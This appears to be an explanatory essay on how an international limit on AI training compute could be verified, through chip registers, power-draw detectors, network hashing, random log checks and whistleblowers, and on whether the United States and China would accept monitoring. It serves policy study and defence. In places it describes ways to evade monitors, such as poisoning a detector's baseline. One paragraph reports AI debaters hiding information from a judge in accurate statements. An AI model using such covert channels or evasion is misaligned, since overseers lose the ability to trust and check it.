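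Video visits require less travel, but the host might use AI to fake the video. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours, too little time to fetch them from another country. Under a treaty, owners could send them to a neutral site instead. The burden on owners would be small, since a study of 1,056 chips at one American supercomputing centre found that staff already replaced about 0.45% a year. But these methods are meant to catch companies and smugglers, and a government could also use its customs officers and spies to deceive inspectors.

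### Watching the chips at work

Inspectors who have found a chip still need to know whether it is training a model or running a finished one (inference). The electric current that the chip draws gives some indication. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip sat idle, ran a small language model or trained it. Kimpson's software learned only the current patterns of the permitted work, idling and inference, and flagged everything else.

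The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Kimpson summarises two earlier tests from 2026, which used software that had learned from labelled examples of training and inference. That software was right 97% or 98% of the time, but its detection rate fell to between 43% and 88% against some disguises it had not seen before. One of the two teams then added a second check that raised the detection rate to at least 98%.

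Kimpson's method depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the recording, the software learns to treat training as normal. When training made up about 5% of one part of the recording, the software missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

Kimpson also tested the detector on only one chip running a small model, not in a data centre. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. But a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms on many chips at once. Kimpson did not test this approach, or whether the detector works against an operator who studies it and adjusts the disguise.

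Inspectors could also monitor a data centre's network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and compute hashes of all the traffic. The other country would receive only the hashes. It could later pick some of them and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, which would check whether the declared work could have produced it. An optical splitter would give the operator a copy of everything the device sent out, so the operator could confirm that it sent only hashes.

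The device would make it hard to get a model trained in an undeclared run out of the building unnoticed, but it would not stop the run itself. It would work only if guards or cameras ensured there were no other cables. Cankaya and colleagues have designed the device but not yet built a working one. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

A simpler idea is to limit how fast groups of chips can communicate. Chips training a model together constantly exchange large updates, while a model that answers questions sends out only a little text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to everything else. Inspectors would have to see the wiring but not the code, and engineers could build such a system with minor changes to existing technology.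 The limit will become less reliable if researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication.

Secure hardware could reveal more about the AI work being done. Some Nvidia chips already offer confidential computing, which runs approved code in a sealed environment that hides data and model weights. Inspectors could use it to test a declared model without seeing its weights and confirm that the developer had not substituted a weaker one. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that today's chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state, and that the science of testing models is at an early stage.

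Engineers could instead put a separate secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. The processor could save memory snapshots or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. Both countries would need to be sure that nobody had altered the processor at the factory. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no single technique able to guarantee this against a highly capable opponent, so their design avoids processors that both sides have to trust.

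### Checking the log

Snapshots, sensors and declarations together produce a log of what each chip was supposedly doing. Inspectors could check the log by repeating some of the declared work and comparing the results. Shavit rules out repeating all of it, partly because developers would not hand over their data and weights. Inspectors would therefore choose short segments at random and re-run them in a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such a facility "a tall order". Repeating an AI computation also does not always give exactly the same numbers, so inspectors would have to accept small differences, and an operator might try to hide something in them.

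The arithmetic of random checks favours the inspectors. If a fraction p of the segments in the log is false, the chance of finding at least one in k random checks is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of a log's segments are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, however long the log is. This assumes that inspectors always recognise a false segment when they check it. If they did so only half the time, they would need about twice as many checks.

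But falsifying 1% of a very large log could hide several large training runs. A million H100s working for a year could complete about 1,260 runs of 10²⁵ operations each, and 1% of their time is enough for 12. A single hidden run would take up about 0.08% of the log. Inspectors would have a 21% chance of finding it with 300 checks, and would need about 3,800 checks to reach 95%. That is still very few compared with the nearly nine billion hours of chip time in the log.

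Inspectors do not have to account for every hour of computing time, provided that the unexplained hours could not add up to a violation. If they could not account for 5% of the computing time at a site with 10,000 H100s, the unexplained time would take 19 months to add up to a run of 10²⁵ operations. In a country with a million chips, the same 5% would add up to such a run in less than six days, so the share that can remain unexplained shrinks as the stock of chips grows.

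All of this holds only if every chip is in the log. Suppose a country accurately logs 990,000 of its chips and leaves out the other 10,000. Inspectors could check every segment of the log without finding a false one, while the country used the unlogged chips to complete a prohibited run in a month.

### Chips that nobody declared

Undeclared chips are therefore a harder problem than false entries. The IAEA learned this in Iraq, where its early inspections of declared nuclear sites failed to detect a secret weapons programme. Koopmanschap and Barten find that proposals for AI agreements focus more on preventing cheating at known sites than on finding hidden ones, although the search for hidden sites is the part most likely to fail. They do not conclude that most research should go to that search, because progress on the other problems may be easier.

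A register could miss many smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, which would have been about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's at the end of 2025. Fewer than 2% of these chips, gathered in one place, could complete the reference run in a month.

Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. The first started from court cases and press reports about chips that had left legitimate supply chains, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then adjusted for undetected cases and for chips that never reached China. This gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by how much each was likely to sell, which gave about 700,000. The greatest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The Center for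 a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had earlier estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Epoch AI's figure for that year is similar, but the agreement is not very strong evidence because Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

Under an agreement, China would be asked to declare its smuggled chips along with the rest. American officials could not tell whether the declaration was complete, because their records would not show how many chips had been smuggled. Trade statistics might help. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, although differences in how customs officers classify goods could explain some of it.

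A country can also rent chips rather than own them. The US Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or other listed countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. Owners of chips that are already installed may also need a licence if they start renting them to such companies.

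The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed here, 750 chips would complete the reference run in a little over a year. Data centres that already rent out more than this must obtain a licence within 90 days. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers must ask about a data centre's customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The US government will decide on licences case by case, so the rule does not ban such rentals.

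The rule should produce records of who rents chips, which an agreement on AI would need. But those records depend on data centres knowing who their customers really are. A customer could also rent a little from each of several companies. The rule counts linked data centres together, but only if someone notices the link. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this with bank customers who split a large payment to stay below a reporting limit, and notes that a developer with its own chips needs no intermediary. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which investigators could compare with the customer records.

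### Asking the people who work there

People have to install hidden chips, supply them with power and write code for them, and any of these people could reveal that the chips exist. An agreement could protect and reward whistleblowers who report violations through a confidential channel, and let inspectors interview engineers separately and compare their answers. Unlike most technical methods, whistleblowers and interviews could reveal a site that inspectors hadn't thought to look for. They could also expose secrets unrelated to the agreement.

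The chance that a secret project leaks depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. Suppose that each of them has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is then 64% with 50 people and 18% with 10. A state can lower these chances by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families, and engineers who fear such threats will also lie in interviews. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore describes whistleblowing and interviews as simple and well tried but of unclear effectiveness. It also warns that governments could abuse better lie detectors, if someone developed them.

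### How ready are these methods?

| Method | What the monitored country discloses | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | How many chips it has, where they are and who owns them | Companies have many of the records, but nobody has combined them |
| Location checks | The rough location of each chip | Prototype on the H100 |
| Inspections | The layout of a site and anything else in view | Usable at once |
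| Current sensors | When the chips are busy, and with what kind of work | Tested on single chips |
| Hashes of network traffic | The amount and timing of traffic, and some original data to a secure facility | Design only |
| Snapshots and partial re-running | Data, code and weights, to a facility that both sides trust | Needs research and a trusted facility |
| Secure processor beside each chip | Whatever the processor has been approved to report | Not yet proven against a state |
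| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whatever the staff know | Usable with little preparation |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on 18 expert interviews and earlier research, groups verification methods into six layers: security features inside chips, network monitoring, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance mostly by itself, so a country that evaded one would still have to evade the others. If three layers each had a 50% chance of exposing a secret training run, and their failures were independent, at least one would expose it 88% of the time. Layers that share a weakness, such as staff too frightened to talk, would raise the odds of detection less.

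In that report, Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expected that a state could get around the chip, network and sensor layers until research had advanced substantially. The 2026 tests made some of that progress on sensors, but far less than a government would want before relying on sensors to monitor a rival.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly concludes that the great majority of its methods need years of research, though engineers could probably design and test one version of the secure add-on processor in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. The paper still considers many agreements verifiable even if governments needed them very soon, because countries with enough political will could make up for missing technology with more access, for instance by letting inspectors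 count the chips and install cameras. However, this quicker route also exposes the most to the other side.

### Why a limit on compute ages

A limit of 10²⁵ operations is a proxy for what a model can do, which is what governments care about. The proxy gets worse as developers find more efficient methods. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. After five years, a model that once took a month to train on 10,000 H100s would take a month on about 300. If the limit stayed the same, the developer would no longer have to declare the run.

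Governments could lower the limit, but that would make it harder to enforce. Under Shavit's assumptions, a limit 32 times lower would raise the number of chip checks in a country with 100,000 chips from about 770 a year to about 24,000. Inspectors would also have to watch many more data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, while between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts.

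The growing number of chips creates a similar problem even if algorithms don't improve. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was doubling every nine months. If the total computing power of all AI chips grew at that pace, it would be 16 times as large after three years. A run of 10²⁵ operations would then use a sixteenth of its former share of the world's chips, and inspectors would need about 16 times as many random checks to find it.

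A limit on training also does not cover inference, the computation that happens when people use a model. A developer can get better answers from the same model by letting it work on a problem for longer, as DeepSeek's R1 does, or by running many copies at once. Current sensors like Kimpson's would not flag this, because they treat inference as permitted work. Developers can also improve a finished model with further training, which takes much less compute than the original run. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare therefore limits this later training separately, to a tenth of the compute it allows for the original run.

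A large run also does not have to take place in one building. As methods for training across distant sites improve, several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could share a run that none of them could finish quickly alone. Inspectors who looked at each site separately might see nothing unusual. The rule would have to apply to the whole run, so inspectors would have to monitor quite small sites and compare records from different companies.

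### Finding a violation before the model is finished

Discovering an illegal model after training might justify a penalty, but it would not reliably remove the model, because someone may already have copied its weights. Shavit points out that people could then run the model on ordinary consumer chips, which no proposed register would cover. By contrast, inspectors who find an illegal warship after its launch can still demand that its owner scrap it.

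The inspections in Shavit's main example find a training run within 30 days of its end, which may be too late. Shavit suggests having inspectors look for runs at a fraction of the legal limit and checking chips continuously. Looking for runs at a tenth of the limit would take about ten times as many checks. Even then, 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁵ operations in three days, before an inspector received permission to travel. Only always-on sensors or network monitors could give a warning that early, and they are among the less proven methods.

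An agreement also needs a way to respond to warnings. If inspectors could not quickly explain an alarm, it could require the owner to switch off the chips concerned until they did. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a reliable last resort, since it is much easier to confirm that a chip is off than to establish what it is computing. Some proposals go further and call for chips that stop working unless their owner regularly obtains a new licence. This could prevent a prohibited run instead of only detecting it, but not on older chips or secretly made ones that lack the licensing feature.

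## Would rival governments accept AI monitoring?

The methods in the last section work only if the monitored country allows them. Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that better methods could make a country less willing to allow monitoring. His test case is a US-Chinese agreement much like the one above, under which developers must declare any training run over a set size and let the other side monitor it. Neither country would have to stop or slow down, but each would get warning of what the other was building and so have less reason to mobilise in a panic.

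### How doubt and fear of spying feed each other

Daley argues that the fear of spying creates a cycle. A government that fears monitors will spy limits what they can see, which makes them less sure that it is complying. Politicians and officials in the rival country who dislike the agreement point to this doubt and demand stronger proof. Monitors can provide that proof only with more access, and asking for it revives the fear of spying.

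Less access does leave more doubt. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated from tests on Nvidia A100 chips that an inspector with only a power meter might be unable to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of a machine's declared capacity, but that extra access and restrictions, such as re-running the declared work, could cut this to about 6%. (The first figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.)

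The loop could block a workable agreement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each unit of access adds 10 percentage points to the chance of catching a secret run and exposes secrets worth 5 to the monitored country, which will tolerate a total loss of up to 40. If its rival wants a 60% chance of detection, six units of access are enough, and the loss is 30. If opponents of the deal raise the required chance to 90%, monitors need nine units, the loss rises to 45, and the monitored country refuses.

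Better analysis should help monitors check compliance with the same data, but it could also reveal more about a country's other activities. Daley gives mundane examples, such as a series of summary reports that may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, or a record of chip failures that may show how reliable a country's computing power is. Software could combine these reports with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out when the next model is due. The rival can also keep the data and analyse it again in 2030 with newer software, so a cautious government has to worry about tools that do not exist yet.

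In the example, suppose AI raises the detection from each unit of access to 15 points and the exposure to 12. Monitors then need only four units to reach 60%, but those four expose secrets worth 48, so the deal fails. If exposure rose only to 7, four units would expose 28, and agreement would become easier. So Daley is right that a stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement, but whether it does depends on whether detection or exposure increases faster, and nobody has measured that for AI.

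### Answering one question and no others

Daley calls his main remedy filterability. A monitoring system is filterable if the answer to the compliance question can be separated from the country's other secrets, and if the country can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A promise that inspectors will ignore what they are not supposed to see does not make a system filterable. The body running the system would have to state what each instrument could reveal, test how much leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other data, and limit how long it keeps any information.

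Filterability would also make a refusal more informative. The forum post *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession* makes this argument. Suppose, as in the running example, that there is a 20% chance that a rival is secretly sprinting towards a much stronger AI system, and that a sprinting rival would refuse monitoring 90% of the time. A refusal raises the estimate only to 27% if monitoring exposes so much that innocent rivals also refuse 60% of the time, but to 69% if it exposes so little that they refuse only 10% of the time. "Confession" is still too strong a word, because an innocent government may refuse if it doesn't believe that the filter works. Others can also badly misread a refusal, as they did with Iraq's obstruction of inspectors.

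Engineers have tried to use mathematics to verify AI without exposing the secrets of states or companies, and an article in Lawfare argues that new tools can do this. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could in principle use one to prove that a secret training run stayed under a limit, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, citing Shavit, notes that such proofs are still too inefficient for runs of that size.

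Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no method can always keep the secret from the checker when a check depends on something outside the computation, such as an expert's judgement or a laboratory measurement. Faster computers will not remove this limit. The proof uses an enormous table in which each row stands for a possible secret and each column for a test. Someone claims to know a row that passes every test. A cheat could pick any row and invent its results, and the checker can catch this only by looking up the real results for that row. The checker must therefore learn which row it is, and that reveals the secret.

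The result applies to some of the things governments would most like to check, such as whether experts would judge a secret model safe, which is an outside judgement. It does not rule out a secret check of the number of operations in a training run, because counting them is ordinary arithmetic. Chiesa and colleagues also found a way round the problem, in which the expert, laboratory or sensor digitally signs each answer. The developer can then prove that it holds properly signed answers to all the required questions without showing them. But the signer still sees the questions, and Washington and Beijing would need to agree on a signer they both trust to sign only genuine answers and to guard its signing key.

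Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they want to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how it works. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes one kind of information barrier, in which inspectors compare the object with a "golden copy", a warhead already accepted as genuine. The host adds a mask, whose composition the inspectors don't know, to the measurement. If the mask contributes 5 to a reading and the warhead 7, the inspectors see 12 for both objects and know that they match, but cannot work out the warhead's share. It is harder to see what the golden copy would be for AI, since two lawful training runs can differ in almost every detail and a mismatch would prove little.

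In June 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which describes a design close to what Daley wants. Like the cable device described earlier, its recorders would send the other country only hashes. When the other country challenged a random sample, the operator would feed the original data into sealed computers, which would give an answer in a format agreed beforehand. The data would never leave the site, even in encrypted form. Machines from different suppliers would repeat the same calculation and compare results, so neither country would have to trust a chip made by the other. The target cost is below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. The design still relies on guards, cameras and inspections to stop anyone tampering with the devices, and the guards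 could observe other things at the site.

Truthful answers can leak information if there are enough of them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that when AI systems argue before a judge, a debater can pass hidden information to the judge through its choice among acceptably accurate statements, and that the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Treaty monitoring is a different setting, but it could have a similar weakness. A single yes-or-no answer about whether a site was training a large model reveals very little, but a year of daily answers would reveal the laboratory's training schedule.

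Practical tests have been small. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks, but says this work does not show that a whole monitoring regime could keep secrets from a hostile state. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes a temporary secure environment where an evaluator can test a company's model without either side seeing the other's material. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), researchers have done something like this with a small language model, but would need far more efficient techniques for frontier systems.

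### Giving the secrets to a third party

A neutral body could see the raw data and report only whether a country had complied. Daley suggests a technical secretariat that both governments would run together. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has a duty to protect the industrial secrets its inspectors learn. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead, quotes that duty, but its technical body would pass everything it collected to both powers, and each would judge compliance for itself. Neither would have to trust a go-between, but each would receive all of the other's declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, which is nearly the opposite of filterability.

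Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches?* that inspections by international bodies play a disproportionate role in adversarial cases, and they take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters. For near-term agreements, they still give priority to government oversight of laboratories while diplomats lay the groundwork for an international body. Some treaties also let a state demand an inspection of another state it suspects of a violation. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, observes that states have historically not invoked this right when the suspect had a great power as a patron. For AI, it proposes that unusual computing activity automatically trigger inspections, so that no government has to make the accusation. An agreement between the United States and China would need this less, since each readily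 accuses the other, and false alarms would also trigger inspections.

### How much verification is enough?

Governments have to decide how much risk of cheating to accept, and technical measurements can't settle that question. Daley takes this point from Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification. Scientists can say how small an explosion their seismographs will detect and how often they will mistake an earthquake for an explosion. Politicians then decide whether that is adequate, as they did when choosing between three and seven inspections a year.

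The debate over muffled nuclear tests shows how opponents of an agreement can use a real technical doubt against it. A bomb that explodes inside a large enough underground cavity shakes the ground much less. American scientists raised the possibility in 1959, and a test in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966 confirmed that the effect was large. Opponents of a test ban concluded that no ban could be verified. Supporters replied that a cheat would have to find suitable rock, dig an enormous hole unnoticed, keep the radioactive gas in and risk the consequences of being caught. Both sides had the physics roughly right but disagreed about how much to assume in the cheat's favour.

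The MIRI draft offers a more explicit standard, borrowed from computer security. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught is greater than the expected gain. If a country would gain 10 from a secret run and lose 100 if caught, monitors need only a more than 10% chance of catching it. If it would lose only 20, they need more than 50%. This standard is clearer than "adequate", but applying it still takes political judgment, because the loss depends on how other governments would respond to a violation, and a sceptic can always say that they would do very little.

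Past treaties differ in how much checking they allow. The Alva Myrdal Centre scored the strictness of verification in 31 arms control agreements, using six features such as how far inspectors could go and whether they were independent. A government could use these scores to rank treaties by strictness, but not to judge which were strict enough.

Joint technical work can at least reduce disagreements before treaty negotiations begin. In 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, in which seismologists from both Cold War blocs designed a shared system for detecting nuclear tests. They tried it out in three large exercises, beginning in 1984, when US-Soviet relations were very poor. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted much of what they had developed. The treaty's monitoring network has since detected every nuclear test North Korea has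 announced, including the first, in 2006, which was smaller than a kiloton.

Even with good instruments available, the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, with verification among the main objections, and it has never entered into force. Daley recommends an AI counterpart to the group but worries that the original took twenty years. He suggests short rounds of testing, perhaps unofficial at first, in which laboratories, chipmakers and independent scientists would learn what a monitoring system can detect, what it leaks and how fast it gives warning. They would agree on the threat and disclose their funding in advance, to keep opponents from inventing a new technical objection every time a deal came close. Opponents could probably still invent one, but they would have to explain why nobody had thought it worth testing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026)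 warns that research on verification could serve as a guide for evaders, so the testers would also have to keep some of their methods secret.

### Do both sides want a deal?

All of this assumes that the two governments would want an agreement if they could verify it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that extreme risks to everyone can push rivals to cooperate, although each will hold back if it can't trust the other to cooperate. Daley's bargain could appeal even to a government that doesn't fear AI, because such a government might still want to avoid being surprised by the technology.

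Weisiger thinks today's leaders are not frightened enough to bargain over nuclear weapons. A crisis might change that, but leaders could also draw the wrong lesson from it. If nuclear threats over Ukraine seemed to work, Russia might keep making them. Weisiger considers a false alarm like that of 1983 more likely between the United States and China, but doubts that such scares did much to change minds in the Cold War. Similarly, an AI accident might frighten both governments into talks, or it might convince one of them that it needed to get ahead before the next accident.

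A leader may also prefer to keep its rival uninformed. Suppose that mutual warning is worth 5 to each country because it avoids panicked spending, that lasting dominance is worth 100 to the leader and -100 to the laggard, and that giving warning halves the leader's chance of dominance. The leader should then accept mutual warning only if it puts its chance of dominance without warning below 10%. At 4%, it would give up 2 to gain 5, but at 30% it would give up 15 for the same gain. Daley accepts this point, and his proposal is for a world in which neither side expects a small lead to last.

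The laggard could offer concessions in return for the leader's consent. At 30%, the leader loses 10 overall from the agreement and the laggard gains 20, so concessions worth 15, perhaps on trade or in some other dispute, would leave both better off. But offering concessions would show how worried the laggard is, which may encourage the leader to ask for more or to keep racing.

Whether governments would accept monitoring therefore depends largely on how likely lasting dominance is and how much it would be worth. James Fearon argues in the Perry World House collection that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not free any country from the fear of nuclear retaliation. A plan to destroy all of a rival's weapons at once would be extremely complicated and impossible to rehearse, and the rival could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably and keep its command systems off the network. If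 Fearon is right, a leader gives up much less by accepting monitoring. But in the same collection Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, and that companies seeking investment have good reasons to exaggerate it. A government that wrongly expects a monopoly could therefore refuse monitoring to protect it.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection, expect the leading powers to reach major advances at about the same time, which should make a deal easier. They still place AI in the dead zone described earlier, because inspectors trying to understand a general-purpose AI model might need its algorithms, training data and details of how the army and the economy use it.

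Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" instead, a group of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI, for instance with special hardware, watermarks or safety procedures. Companies might join for access to government contracts and to markets that would otherwise exclude them. This would preserve the chance of limiting military systems later. But a mark identifies only the systems that carry it. A government could hide a military project by running an unmarked civilian model, and rivals would again have to ask to inspect it. Vaynman and Volpe also assumed in 2025 that breakthroughs would be fairly visible because companies would publicise them. That assumption looks less safe now that companies keep finished, powerful models for internal use.

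Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, similarly suggest, on technical grounds, that the time for AI arms control may not have come and that governments should begin with confidence-building measures. Private companies lead AI development, and the product is digital and may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. Researchers also have no accepted way to measure whether an AI system will do harm, whereas nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements that any trained expert could repeat. This objection is strong against limits on what a model may do, but weaker against Daley's proposal, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity.

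### What the two governments say about limits

Neither government has publicly proposed a limit on AI development that the other could check. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In the remarks quoted earlier, Trump wanted to leave the technology as it is, and Bessent insisted that American companies keep their lead. China published its own plan the same week, calling for international cooperation and a new world AI organisation. Xi has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control, but he has not offered to let foreigners inspect Chinese data centres.

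| Position | What it predicts | How it fits so far |
|---|---|---|
| Shared danger or mutual warning makes a deal possible | Both sides accept narrow monitoring, probably after a scare | They have agreed to talk and to report incidents, but not to any monitoring |
| A leader that expects lasting dominance refuses | The United States resists limits while it is ahead, and China is keener | American statements fit well, but China has not asked for monitoring either |
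| Traditional arms control does not suit AI | Both avoid limits on models and prefer hotlines, standards and rules on use | Fits both governments |

The third position fits the evidence best, though partly because it predicts the least. Two governments that had not got round to negotiating would look much the same. American statements also fit the second position, but a president who privately wanted a deal might talk the same way, since looking eager would lead the other side to demand more. China's warmer language is weak evidence too, because a country that is behind loses nothing by calling for cooperation.

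A change in circumstances could help show which position is right. If China caught up and American officials became interested in monitoring while Chinese officials lost interest, the second position would look right. If both governments still avoided monitoring after a serious accident, with neither clearly ahead, the third would. Joint technical tests of the kind Daley recommends could provide evidence sooner. A government that paid for them and opened one of its own data centres as a test site would be giving up money and some secrecy, although its rival might reasonably suspect it of taking part to learn how to cheat.
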